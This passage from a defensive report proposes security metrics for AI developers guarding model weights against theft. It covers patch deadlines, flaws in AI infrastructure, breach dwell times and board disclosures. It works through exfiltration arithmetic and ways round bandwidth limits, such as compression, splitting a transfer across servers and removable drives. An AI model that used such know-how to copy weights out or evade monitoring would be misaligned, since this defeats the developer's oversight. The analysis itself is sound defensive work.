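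*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in a venture capital firm's newsletter, describes such an attack. On 31 August 2026, one operator directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management server common in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning, the attack compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap open-weight model. In October, attackers tried to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, about 12 hours before the fix was released.

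Earlier data had suggested a smaller effect. VulnCheck found that 45% more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck called the impact "real but modest". However, its data end in June, before the autumn attacks, and the DBIR's data end in October 2025. The count of AI-discovered flaws is also weak evidence of how quickly AI can turn any published flaw into an attack.

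The print-server campaign is the more important evidence for thresholds set in weeks. A company with a seven-day deadline could have been compliant, with a green indicator, when the agents broke in on the fourth day. Even seven days is ambitious by ordinary standards. Only about half of Marsh's insurance clients had such a target for critical flaws, and in each of four years, 58% to 63% of the exploited flaws in Qualys's data were still open a week after detection. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, relays Verizon's suggestion that this pace may be the upper limit, or "speed of light", for patching that depends on human approval.

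The US government has moved to patching deadlines measured in days. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that the three-day limit in CISA's directive is partly a response to hackers' use of AI, and that agencies can meet it by fixing a system, disabling it or taking it off the internet. In October, CISA gave agencies until Thursday of the same week to deal with exploited PHP flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Cloud providers that serve the government must follow matching rules from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies them, calls their usual monthly scans "insufficient" and tells them to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

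An AI developer could do the same for systems with a route to its weights, by measuring the hours each system is exposed until staff patch, disable or disconnect it. It would also need to record whether anyone checked for an intruder, because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance directs agencies to preserve evidence and patch within 24 hours, then report within 72 hours on whether anyone had broken in, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

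### Flaws in AI infrastructure

AI developers run ordinary laptops and servers, but their weights pass through more specialised software. Three kinds of this software have had serious flaws: containers, which are isolated environments for running programs and let many jobs share a server; schedulers, which assign jobs to machines; and inference servers, which load the weights and answer users' requests.

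| Component | Documented flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Container tools | CVE-2025-23266 in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | Break out of a container and control the server beneath it |
| Inference servers | CVE-2025-23319 in NVIDIA's Triton, combined with two related flaws | Take over the server without logging in |
| Cluster schedulers | CVE-2023-48022 in Ray | Submit jobs to the cluster without a password |
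| Model-file formats | CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch | Run code on the machine of anyone who loads a booby-trapped model file |
| Server firmware | CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC | Control a server remotely, beneath its operating system |

Taking over an inference server can be enough to steal the model, since the server holds the weights in memory in usable form. Attackers could exploit the PyTorch flaw even in a loading mode that PyTorch's developers had recommended as safe. Package registries, which supply software to a company's machines, pose a different risk: one altered package can reach every machine that installs it. Flaws in OpenAI's registry contributed to one of the 2026 incidents.

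Attackers have begun to use such flaws. VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of its total. The products included Ray, Ollama (which runs models), LiteLLM (which routes requests to them) and MLflow (which tracks trained models). Intruders used two flaws to break into decoys running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. They collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. Neither flaw was in CISA's KEV catalogue, so a developer that prioritized only its entries would have treated both as routine.

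Some weaknesses may not enter a backlog. Ray's maker long disputed that the missing password check was a flaw, because it had designed Ray for trusted networks, and a scanner that skips disputed entries will not report it. Researchers also install AI tools in their own containers, which company scanners may not examine. A rising count can also mislead, because a developer's backlog may grow when more people look for flaws in the software it has always used. Condon (2026), in *Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)*, notes that security researchers have made AI platforms a priority.

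### Exceptions and zero-days

Most models are trained on chips called GPUs. Updating a GPU's driver means stopping the jobs on its machine, and firmware updates usually require a restart. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. The team can save its progress and pause the run, but expensive hardware then sits idle, so managers have a strong reason to grant a patching exception until the run ends.

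Such exceptions can disappear from the figures. Suppose a developer has 1,200 open instances of critical flaws, and 1,000 of them are the same driver flaw repeated on every server in a training cluster. If the security team accepts the risk of the driver flaw for 90 days and removes its instances from the overdue count, the dashboard shows 200. Qualys's survival curves have the same gap, because the analysts excluded records that customers had marked as "ignored". A scanner may also report a flaw as fixed once the new software is on the disk, even if the old version keeps running until the next restart. A board needs to see the number of exceptions separately, with the age of the oldest, its expiry date and whatever protects the machines in the meantime. The machines with the longest exceptions may hold the developer's newest weights.

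No version of the backlog includes zero-days, because scanners can check only for published flaws. Qualys studied 52 prominent exploited vulnerabilities and found that attackers had used 26 of them before disclosure. That sample favours well-known cases, and VulnCheck's broader sample suggests the share is closer to a quarter. Before these flaws were disclosed, a company with an empty backlog was as exposed to them as any other user of the same software.

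State attackers are the most likely to know of unpublished flaws. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes espionage groups that target routers and remote-access devices, which typically lack monitoring software. State attackers also use published flaws, so fast patching still blocks some of their attacks.

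## Incident-response records: dwell time, time to detect and time to respond

An attacker who knows an unpublished flaw can break into a fully patched network. Whether the attacker then steals the weights depends partly on how soon the company notices the intrusion and cuts off access. Firms that investigate break-ins publish yearly statistics on how long detection and response take, and companies can report the same measures to their own boards.

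### One intrusion, several clocks

The measures differ in when the clock starts and stops. The following theft is invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | An intruder logs in to a remote-access device with a stolen password |
| 1 March, 09:29 | The intruder moves to a second machine |
| 20 March, 02:00 | The intruder starts copying the weights out |
| 20 March, 14:00 | Monitoring software raises an alert |
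| 21 March, 10:00 | An analyst reads the alert and recognises a theft |
| 21 March, 13:00 | The security team disconnects the server |

Dwell time here, from the first login to the analyst's discovery, is 20 days and one hour. Time to detect runs from a harmful event to its recognition, which is 32 hours if the harmful event is the copying. Time to respond, from recognition to containment, is three hours.

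Companies define "time to contain" in two ways. Some measure it from recognition, which makes it the same as the time to respond. Others measure it from the start of the copying, which is more useful for weights because it covers the whole period in which data could leave. On the second definition, used from here on, the time to contain is the time to detect plus the time to respond, or 35 hours.

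Because the alert went unread for 20 hours, a company could report a detection time shorter than the full 32 hours. If it stops the clock when its software raises the alert, it will report 12 hours and omit the time in which nobody read the alert. Starting the clock at the alert gives 20 hours, which omits the 12 hours of copying before it.

The choice of average matters as much. Suppose a company discovers five intrusions in a year, after 1, 3, 9, 20 and 400 days. The median dwell time is nine days and the mean is almost 87. The median describes an ordinary case well, but it would still be nine days if the longest intrusion had lasted 4,000. The mean here depends almost entirely on the longest intrusion. A company with so few cases would do better to show its board the whole list.

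### Responders' caseloads

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The global median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outside party reported it. Victims found the intrusion in 52% of cases, outside parties reported it in 34%, and the attackers announced it in the remaining 14%.

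Other figures measure the attacker's speed. Breakout time is the period between first entry and the move to another machine, which was 29 minutes in the invented case. That was also the 2025 average for financially motivated attackers, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026), and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the 2025 average as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data began to leave within four minutes of entry in one intrusion. Many criminals divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the attack. Mandiant found that the median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

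A breakout time of minutes is compatible with a dwell time of weeks, since an intruder can reach a second machine within half an hour and then stay unnoticed for months. A company has to respond within minutes to confine an intruder to the first machine, probably by letting software disconnect machines without waiting for an analyst. It also needs people who search for intruders without waiting for an alert, so that they can find any who have already spread.

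None of these figures is a good benchmark for a single company. Mandiant sees only the cases it is hired to investigate, and a company whose own staff stop an intruder within an hour presumably has less reason to call. A developer with a median dwell time of ten days could therefore be below Mandiant's figure and still be slow compared with well-defended companies.

### When the attacker makes the announcement

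The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases fell from 146 days in 2015 to ten by 2023, according to Kovacs's *M-Trends 2026: Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds* (2026), an article in SecurityWeek. Better detection may explain part of the fall. Ransomware may explain another part, because attackers reveal themselves when they encrypt a company's files and demand payment. In the ransomware cases of 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time, slightly more often than they discovered it themselves.

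A change in the mix of attackers can greatly change the median dwell time even if no defender gets better or worse. Suppose companies always discover spies after 120 days, and ransomware gangs always announce themselves after five days. If 60 of 100 cases are espionage and the rest are ransomware, the median is 120 days, but it falls to five days if only 40 are espionage.

The rise in 2025 seems to be the same effect in reverse. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. The median for each of these two categories was 122 days. The share of victims who discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%, so the overall median rose even though detection apparently improved.

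Someone who steals weights to use them has no reason to tell the developer, so the median dwell time for espionage (122 days) is a better guide to such thefts than the overall median (14 days).

### BRICKSTORM and missing logs

Some intrusions last much longer. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program through which an intruder can return. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups with suspected links to China used it against American law firms, technology companies, and software and outsourcing providers. The intruders remained undetected for 393 days on average, a figure that Mandiant repeated in its 2026 report.

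They did so by installing the backdoor on systems that generally lack monitoring software, namely network appliances and the servers that manage virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). The intruders logged in with valid passwords and in several cases downloaded whole code repositories through the ordinary web interface. One log records them cloning a domain controller, a server that holds a network's account data, in under five minutes and deleting the clone 28 minutes after they began. They never switched the clone on, so the security software installed on it never ran.

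The length of such an intrusion is uncertain. In many of these cases the company had already deleted the logs from the time of entry, and investigators could not establish how the intruders got in. If investigators date the start from the oldest surviving trace, the calculated dwell time is only a minimum. Mandiant calls the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days insufficient, and recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. A year is still four weeks shorter than the average BRICKSTORM dwell time.

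The end date can be wrong too. At one victim, the intruders installed a copy of BRICKSTORM after the company had begun its investigation, with a timer set to keep it silent for months. A company in that position could declare the intrusion contained and report a good response time while the intruder still had a way in.

A board that receives dwell times should therefore also be told how long the company keeps its logs and what share of its devices, including network appliances, send logs.

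### Intrusions nobody found

As with insurance claims, the statistics leave out undiscovered intrusions, which have no recorded dwell time. If the company with five intrusions had never found the one that lasted 400 days, its median would have been six days instead of nine, and its mean about eight instead of 87. A company could also lower both figures by no longer monitoring its network appliances, because it would stop finding the intruders who hide there.

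Average patching times have a similar problem when they leave out flaws that are still open. A company can correct these averages with a survival curve because it has a list of the open flaws, but it can't do the same for dwell time because it has no list of the intruders still in its systems.

Dwell-time figures also lag behind the intrusions they measure. Mandiant groups cases by the year of the investigation, so a 393-day intrusion in the 2025 figures began in 2024 or earlier. An intrusion that began in 2025 and stays hidden until 2027 is missing from those figures. Because the newest figure partly reflects old failures, a board cannot treat it as a leading indicator.

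The share of known intrusions that the company discovered itself is harder to distort. If monitoring deteriorates, outsiders will discover more of the known intrusions and the share will fall. But this share also excludes intrusions that nobody found. A company has to stage attacks itself to get a detection rate with a known denominator, because it then knows when each attack began even if its defenders never notice it.

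### How long the copying takes

Dwell time is of little use for assessing theft without a rough estimate of what an intruder could take in that time. An intruder could copy a five-gigabyte customer database in 40 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Model weights are much larger, and RAND (2024) expected their size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

Transfer time is the file size divided by the outbound bandwidth. A byte is eight bits, so one terabyte is eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second and just over nine days at ten megabits per second.

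One terabyte is a realistic size for model weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives 1.56 terabytes for the published weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small open model sixteenfold with little loss of ability, though the recipient would have to do some further training to restore it. They found signs that larger models may compress better, but their main tests used models far smaller than frontier ones. The last column below applies the sixteenfold reduction to one terabyte.

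| Outbound bandwidth | 1 TB | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 1 TB shrunk sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 35 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days | 5.8 days |

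If a developer limits outbound traffic to one of these bandwidths, the matching entry is how long it has to detect and stop the copying before the thief has the complete file. In the invented theft, containment took 35 hours. At 100 megabits per second, the thief would have copied one terabyte in 22 hours, about ten hours before the analyst read the alert. At ten megabits per second, the thief would have had 16% of the file when the team disconnected the server. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

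### Detection time and bandwidth together

The time to contain divided by the transfer time is the fraction of the file that has left by the time the team stops the transfer. If the ratio is above 1, the thief finishes the transfer before the team can stop it.

Suppose a developer with one terabyte of weights contains a transfer in 12 hours and limits outbound traffic to 100 megabits per second. The ratio of the data a thief could send out in that time to the size of the weights is 0.54. Over the next year, the security team cuts the time to four hours, and an infrastructure team raises the limit to one gigabit per second to serve more customers. A dashboard of response times shows a threefold improvement, but the ratio has risen to 1.8, so a thief could now take all the weights. A board that saw only the bandwidth limit could make the opposite mistake and object to a higher limit that much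 faster detection had made safe.

The responders' dwell times give an idea of how low a limit would have to be. They are only rough substitutes for the time to contain, because dwell time starts at first entry, a thief may need weeks to find the weights, and a large transfer may be easier to notice than a quiet intruder. If a thief had the whole dwell time for copying, the limit would have to be below 6.6 megabits per second to keep one terabyte from leaving within Mandiant's 14-day median. It would have to be below 0.76 megabits per second for the 122-day espionage median and below 0.24 megabits per second for BRICKSTORM's 393 days. If the thief can shrink the file sixteenfold, each limit must be divided by sixteen.

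Such limits are feasible for a single group of machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 128 GPUs answering users in text need to send out only about 17 kilobytes (0.14 megabits) per second. A one-terabyte file would take almost two years to send at that rate. But a developer with 1,000 such groups sends out 136 megabits per second, and a thief who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the file from each and finish in about 16 hours. A service that also produces images, speech or video needs more bandwidth.

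A limit on the total volume avoids this difficulty. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only ten gigabytes leave a system, a thief can have taken at most ten. A strict limit can also hold up legitimate users, so they looked for ways to send the same answers in less data. They reduced text to about 3% of its size by having the model rewrite each answer briefly before encoding it. Some developers already restrict outbound traffic, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a preliminary version of such restrictions.

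The ratio uses a single detection time, but actual detection times vary. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 10%, detection takes about ten days on average, and a thief who needs 9.3 days, the time to transfer one terabyte at ten megabits per second, succeeds 38% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the transfer would have to take about 44 days, which means limiting the rate to roughly two megabits per second. A developer should therefore aim for a ratio well below 1, and calculate it using its slower detection times as well as the average.

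Assuming a constant p also favours the defender, because it implies that a patient thief will eventually be caught. But if the monitoring cannot recognise the thief's method, p is zero, and a slower transfer takes longer without raising the chance of detection.

### Routes around the limit

The calculation assumes that the bandwidth limit works and covers every connection out of the systems that hold the weights. An intruder with administrator rights might raise the limit or turn it off, and the months of access that BRICKSTORM's operators typically had would be plenty of time to learn how. The limit also has to apply to the combined total of all transfers over long periods, because a thief can send the file in small parts over many weeks.

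A thief can also steal the weights without using the monitored network. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude insiders who can carry a drive out. Copying a terabyte to a portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes and adds no outbound traffic. A second copy of the weights on a less guarded server, in a backup or at a cloud provider has its own outside connection, with its own bandwidth and often less monitoring. A developer could calculate the ratio for each way out of each place that holds a full copy, and report the worst result to its board.

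## Official investigations: what the metrics showed before large breaches

Public inquiries sometimes show what a victim had been measuring before a breach, because investigators obtain internal audits, emails and scan results. Incident responders' statistics pool hundreds of intrusions but don't include this information. Detailed records of this kind exist for the credit bureau Equifax, the software maker SolarWinds, Microsoft, and the US government's personnel office.

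### Equifax: a wrong scan, an old audit and an expired certificate

In 2017, intruders took personal data on 148 million people from Equifax. They entered through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites. The toolkit's makers had published a fix on 7 March. Equifax's policy gave staff 48 hours to fix critical flaws, and on 9 March the security team emailed more than 400 people, telling them to apply the fix within that time. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2019 that the developer who knew about the company's use of Struts was not on the mailing list. His manager was on it but did not forward the message.

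The security team also scanned for Struts that day. According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, which relays a House of Representatives committee's findings, staff ran the scan on the server's root directory and so missed the subdirectory that contained Struts. A second scan on 15 March found nothing either. A dashboard of critical flaws past the 48-hour limit would have shown no Struts flaws. The server stayed unpatched until Equifax took it offline on 30 July, 145 days after the fix appeared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, dated the start of the main attack to 13 May. If the scan had found the server, even a two-month limit would have made the patch due before that attack began.

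In 2015, an internal audit at Equifax accurately reported more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that were over 90 days past their deadlines. The auditors also found that Equifax had no complete inventory of its computers and relied on an "honour system" for patching, two weaknesses that contributed directly to the failure in March 2017. Equifax ran no follow-up audit. No senior executive had to act when staff missed the deadlines, and the chief information officer told Senate investigators that patching was a responsibility "six levels down" from him.

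The third problem was an expired digital certificate. Equifax's equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic needed a valid certificate to decrypt it, and let the traffic through uninspected once the certificate expired. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that Equifax had over 300 expired certificates, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, and that the one for this equipment had lapsed for 19 months. GAO reported that it expired about ten months before the breach. On either account, the equipment could not read the thieves' encrypted traffic during the 76 days of the attack, so its daily chance of detecting them was zero. Staff installed a new certificate on 29 July and saw suspicious traffic almost at once.

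Equifax's measurements failed in three ways: the scan result was wrong, managers did too little about an accurate audit result, and the company had no working alarm for a loss of visibility into its own traffic. Each failure needs a different remedy. A company can catch a faulty scan by planting a known flaw on a test server and checking whether the scanner reports it. An ignored backlog needs a red limit and a named executive who must respond. If nobody is measuring something important, someone first has to notice the omission, which existing dashboards will not show.

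### SolarWinds: low internal scores and a confident public statement

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers used it to break into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye found the backdoor that December while investigating a theft from its own systems. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

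The best evidence of what SolarWinds had measured comes from a lawsuit. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) charged the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, with fraud, alleging that they had misled investors about known cybersecurity risks. The SEC based much of its case on comparing internal assessments with a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described good password rules and access controls.

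SolarWinds scored itself from 0 to 5 in five areas of NIST's cybersecurity framework and gave itself 0 or 1 in several of them for multiple years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024). NYU's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures* summarises two more alleged findings: a 2018 audit found that critical systems broke the company's password policies, and a 2019 assessment found that none of 27 identification and authentication controls were in place. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes a presentation from October 2018, the month SolarWinds returned to the stock market, in which Brown wrote that the "current state of security leaves us in a very vulnerable state".

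Senior managers had at least some of this information. The SEC's *Complaint* cites a January 2018 email to them saying that the part of the Security Statement about software development was false. The SEC argued that they had accurate warnings but publicly claimed the opposite.

No court decided whether that was true. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims about the Security Statement to continue. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) notes that his analysis of the statement covered only access controls and passwords. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) reports that the two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. That November, the SEC instead dropped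 the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and does not say that the allegations were wrong. SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication. The documents are useful evidence of what employees wrote, but the SEC selected them, and its interpretation of them was never tested at trial.

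One dispute in the case matters to any board that receives a framework score. The consultancy Chertoff Group's *SEC Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and its CISO* points out that NIST's framework lists desired outcomes, while a separate NIST catalogue lists specific controls. A company can organise its programme around the framework in good faith and still have few of the controls. It can therefore truthfully say that it follows the framework while scoring 1 out of 5, and only the score shows a board how well protected the company is.

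Better scores might not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. The SEC alleged that the hackers entered through a remote-access weakness that an engineer had warned about in 2018, which would make the low access-control scores relevant. But once inside, they installed malware on the machines that built the company's Orion software, and the malware swapped in an altered file during the build. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificate, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine. Password scores don't measure this kind of tampering, so to detect it the company would have needed to check whether each finished program matched its source code, for example by building it twice on separate systems and comparing the results.

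The lawsuit also gave security staff a reason to measure less and write vaguer assessments, because a frank one could become evidence of fraud. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC would "weaponize" internal risk assessments and deter security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. The dismissal reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, because the SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. A board that sees fewer red readings after such a lawsuit can't tell whether security has improved or staff have become more careful about what they write down.

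### Microsoft: the age of a signing key

In 2023, hackers affiliated with China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private-sector experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

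The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's servers issue a digital token and sign it with a secret key so that other servers can recognise it. Anyone with the key can forge tokens. The hackers' key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks allowed tokens signed with it to also open the mailboxes of companies and government departments.

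Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after a replacement contributed to a major outage, and it had neither an automatic replacement process nor an alert for old keys. Nobody was tracking a simple indicator, the age of the oldest key still in use, which had reached seven years by 2023. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, its servers would have rejected the forged passes, however the hackers had obtained the key. A red limit on key age would also have forced managers to choose openly between risking another outage and keeping an old key in use, much as an expiry date on a patching exception forces a choice about a GPU cluster.

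The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion after its analysts received an alert on 15 June 2023 from a rule they had written to flag unusual mailbox access. The rule depended on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with more expensive subscriptions.

The earliest known access to the mailboxes was in mid-May, which gives a dwell time of about a month, compared with Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage. That month excludes the earlier theft of the key. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that the key had probably leaked through a crash report created in April 2021, but in March 2024 it conceded that it had found no crash report containing the key. Microsoft had not kept the logs needed to settle the question, so the true dwell time may be a few months or more than two years.

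Of the breaches discussed here, this one most resembles a theft of model weights, because the hackers copied a file without its owner noticing. However, a company can cancel a stolen key but not stolen weights. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to key age is the age of the passwords, keys and other credentials that allow someone to read the weights, because replacing these credentials shuts out a thief who has not yet used them.

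### OPM and the yearly scores of federal agencies

US federal agencies have had regular security scores for longer than almost any other organisations. FISMA, a 2002 law updated in 2014, requires each agency to report on its security every year and to have its programme independently evaluated, usually by its inspector general, an internal watchdog. The results go to Congress, and many are public.

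The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had reported serious weaknesses in the agency's security since 2007. In November 2014, the inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 computer systems due for a security approval that year were operating without a valid one, and that none of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a smart card. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down the systems without approval, but OPM kept them running because it needed them to provide its services.

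In 2015, OPM announced that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people, including details of their finances, relationships and mental health. The hackers had used a contractor's login details. House investigators concluded in 2016 that basic required controls, together with faster use of better security tools, could have delayed or even prevented the theft. This looks like a clear case of senior people receiving an accurate warning and not acting on it.

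The timing weakens this case as an example of early warning. The hackers copied the background files in July and August 2014, about three months before the inspector general's report, so only reports from earlier years could have helped. An annual score is too slow to warn of an attack that takes a few months, although it can show that a weakness has lasted for years.

GAO has also questioned whether the scores measure effectiveness. Inspectors general rate agencies on a five-step maturity scale and generally call a programme effective only if it reaches the fourth step. In 2022, GAO reported that a rating of either "effective" or "not effective" was too coarse and asked the government for a finer scale. In 2024, it reported that no more than eight of 23 large civilian agencies were rated "effective" in any one year from 2017 to 2022. Some agencies and inspectors general told GAO that certain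 metrics did not always evaluate their programmes accurately. If an agency is rated "not effective" every year, the rating also cannot show when its security gets worse.

### Organisations with the same readings and no breach

Investigators already know that a breach occurred when they start reviewing the records. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it much more likely than those who were not, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who finds an audit listing 8,500 overdue vulnerabilities may likewise overestimate how likely a breach seemed at the time.

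Official investigations are also a biased sample, because governments investigate companies that have had large breaches and rarely examine those with equally bad audits and no breach. Federal agencies are an exception, because all of them receive evaluations. For 2014, GAO reported that 19 of the 24 largest agencies had security weaknesses serious enough to count as a "material weakness" or "significant deficiency" in their financial reporting controls. Suppose that exactly one of the 24 was going to suffer a catastrophic theft, and that it was certain to be one of the 19. Without the evaluation results, each agency's chance of being the victim would be one in 24, or 4.2%. A bad result would raise that to one in 19, or 5.3%. An official would have been right to demand repairs at all 19 agencies, but could hardly have predicted which one would be breached.

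Two of the inquiries looked at organisations that avoided the same breach. The Senate subcommittee asked Equifax's main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, how they had handled the Struts flaw. Both had been running vulnerable versions. TransUnion began patching within days, and Experian hired a security firm to scan for the flaw, found an affected server and took it offline. The Cyber Safety Review Board compared Microsoft with other large cloud providers and found that the others had security controls for their keys and tokens that Microsoft lacked. These comparisons are much better evidence than the victims' records alone, because they show that finding the server or replacing old keys was feasible at the time. However, they cover few organisations, and the investigators chose what to compare after learning what had gone wrong.

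The SolarWinds inquiry has no such comparison. Scores of 0 and 1 may have been common among software companies of SolarWinds' size, most of which had no Russian backdoor in their products. The Record quotes the judge in the case as saying that the SEC's charges "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation", but in the ruling he was referring to claims about how SolarWinds disclosed the attack after discovering it. The claims he allowed to continue concerned a statement that the SEC could compare with internal documents from the same years.

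It is fairer to judge an old reading against a standard that the organisation had already set for itself. By that test, Equifax's backlog was a warning, because its auditors found thousands of flaws still unpatched long after the company's own deadlines. The insurance studies, which included companies without incidents, also support treating the backlog as a warning, since slow patching was among their best predictors. Microsoft's key was two years past its planned retirement, so its age was a warning too, although nobody was tracking it and no comparable study has tested key age as a predictor. SolarWinds' scores are harder to classify because nothing in the SEC's case indicates that the company had set a minimum score below which somebody had to act, even though a 1 out of 5 sounds alarming now.

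## Company filings and surveys: what boards are told about cybersecurity

Public filings cover thousands of companies, most of which have not suffered a large breach, while official investigations cover only a handful, usually long after the event. Since the end of 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk and to disclose serious incidents within days.

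### The two SEC requirements

Both duties come from a rule that the SEC (2023) adopted after receiving more than 150 comment letters. One is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important news between annual reports. This duty has four steps.

1. After discovering an incident, the company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, which means that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important.
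2. If it is, the company must file within four business days of that decision.
3. The filing describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.
4. If some of this information was missing at first, the company amends the filing later.

The four days run from the decision, so a company can know about an intrusion for weeks before it has to file. The US Attorney General can also allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its customers' call records. It filed on 12 July, 84 days later, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* reproduces part of the filing, which dates the copying to between 14 and 25 April, so it began five days before AT&T heard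 the claim and ended six days after.

Companies rarely have to disclose this much in their filings. The SEC proposed requiring them to state whether anyone had stolen data and whether the incident was over, but it dropped both requirements. Some commenters wanted standardised severity ratings, and others wanted companies to say how they became aware of an incident. The final rule requires neither. Knowing how companies became aware of incidents would have let outsiders calculate how often companies discover intrusions themselves, which is one of the detection measures that is harder to distort.

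Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of disclosure requirements, requires companies to report on cybersecurity under Item 1C of their annual report on Form 10-K. They must say how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, whether they use outside assessors, and which managers are responsible. They must also identify any board committee that oversees these risks and describe "the processes by which the board or such committee is informed" about them (eCFR, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*).

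Neither requirement calls for a security metric. Two developers could both truthfully write that their security chief reports to the audit committee every quarter, even if 40 people can read the model weights at the first company and 4,000 can at the second. The first committee might see that number while the second sees a slide about staff training, and an investor could not tell the companies apart from those statements.

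### Attempts at repeal

Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, and in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) they asked it to rescind Item 106 as well. They argue that descriptions of a company's defences help attackers, and that companies have copied one another until their disclosures look much the same. The associations represent companies that would save money if the requirements were repealed, but investors might also criticise the disclosures for being so similar.

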